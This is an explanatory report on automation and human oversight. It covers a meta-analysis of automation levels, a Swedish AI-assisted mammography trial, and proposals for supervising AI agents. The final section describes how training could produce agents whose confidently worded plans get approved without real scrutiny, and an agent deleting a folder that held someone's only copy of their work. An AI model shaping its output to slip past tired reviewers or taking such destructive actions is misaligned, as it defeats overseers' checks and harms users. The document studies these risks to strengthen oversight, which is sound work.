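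A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. It counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within one of these stages or took over a later stage. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by how well people performed with them and calculated how closely the ranking followed the amount of automation. The result ranges from +1, if performance always improved with more automation, to −1, if it always got worse.

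| | All experiments with data | Experiments in which the machine went from analysing to choosing the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation helped while it worked but made things worse when it broke down. This pattern seemed much stronger once the machine began to choose what to do, so the researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over after a breakdown is a serious concern.

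The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the six experiments that crossed this line, only two appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The method also counts all statistically significant differences equally, so it doesn't show how much worse people did.

"Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped and people had to do the job themselves. Following a wrong recommendation is a different problem, which the meta-analysis counted as a loss of situation awareness. More automation tended to reduce awareness (−0.29 on average). Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

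Students were the participants in all but four of the experiments, and none gave people practice with failures beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and would prefer to base design principles on studies of the complex settings themselves. The general trade-off is still plausible, but a hospital or control room can't use it to decide exactly how to divide work between people and automation.

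### Breast-cancer screening with AI

The strongest evidence that a new division of work can improve results comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

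Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without more false alarms. The remaining cancers were diagnosed between screenings. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Results improved even though radiologists relied heavily on the AI, whose score determined how much human attention each mammogram got.

The gain came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. If the two groups were the same size, the percentages imply that the AI group had roughly 30% more cancers found at screening and 12% fewer found between screenings. The 12% reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial is less conclusive about whether fewer dangerous cancers were missed.

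These results also don't show that radiologists stayed vigilant. Suppose that there are 100 cancers and the AI flags 90 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 69 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10, or 74 in total. With AI, they find 79 of the 90 but only 1 of the other 10, or 80 in total. Screening has improved, yet radiologists have become much worse at catching what the AI misses. (These numbers are invented, but Skitka's students showed the same pattern, doing better overall with an aid while missing far more of the events it didn't announce.)

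Researchers could test for this by running the AI afterwards on the mammograms from standard screening. They could then compare how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found in each group. The risk is greatest for those cancers, because only one radiologist looks at the image and the low score is a reason to expect no cancer.

If the AI's misses are rare enough, a health service may reasonably accept catching fewer of them in exchange for finding more cancers overall. This makes sense as long as the AI's scores remain good, so someone has to keep checking them, especially when a clinic buys a new scanner or starts screening a different group of women.

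### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

AI agents make oversight harder because they take many actions quickly, and the person supervising them is often also the user who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success. Training could then produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without careful checking.

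Their August 2026 paper makes an argument and proposes many remedies, but it reports no new experiment. The argument relies partly on the claim that using AI weakens people's skills, and the evidence for that is mixed for experienced workers. Not all of the remedies depend on this claim, because people who have kept their skills can still stop paying attention. The table compares some of the proposals with the most closely related evidence.

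| Proposal | Nearest evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Plant known errors and see whether people catch them | Practice with missed alarms reduced later misses in a simulator. Hunter and colleagues report no trial of drills at work. |
| Rotate people between assisted and unassisted work | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a flight simulator. |
| Have people record their own view first | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance in 2021, but many people who answer first still switch to wrong advice. |
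| Reward careful oversight | Bonuses for independent work greatly reduced reliance on AI in an image task, with little change in accuracy. |
| Run automatic checks before human review | A second AI model caught all 24 findings that a first had left out. Silent defects in code passed the automatic checks. |
| Track whether people stop asking for information when the stakes rise | None. This is a new proposal. |
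| Track whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | None. This is a new proposal. |

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments on simpler tasks, and none of it shows that a remedy works for someone who supervises agents every day for months.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same. The reviewer might have stopped reading, become quicker at a familiar job, or reasonably begun to spend less time checking a better agent. Planted errors could help distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who speeds up and still catches the errors is probably fine. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without being more careful. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software times each approval can wait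 before clicking.

According to the paper, several of the measures would stay effective even as a person's judgement declines. A scheduled break would, because it happens whether or not anyone feels tired. This is less true of planted errors, which can reveal that a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes but don't catch the real mistakes the reviewer has already approved.

The most practical suggestion may be for agents to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and its user has 20 minutes to review them. The user has six seconds per action if the agent asks about all of them, but four minutes if it asks only about the five that could do serious harm. However, someone must decide in advance which actions need approval, and an ordinary action can be harmful in unusual circumstances. For example, an agent allowed to delete temporary folders without asking would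 delete one even if it contained the only copy of someone's work.
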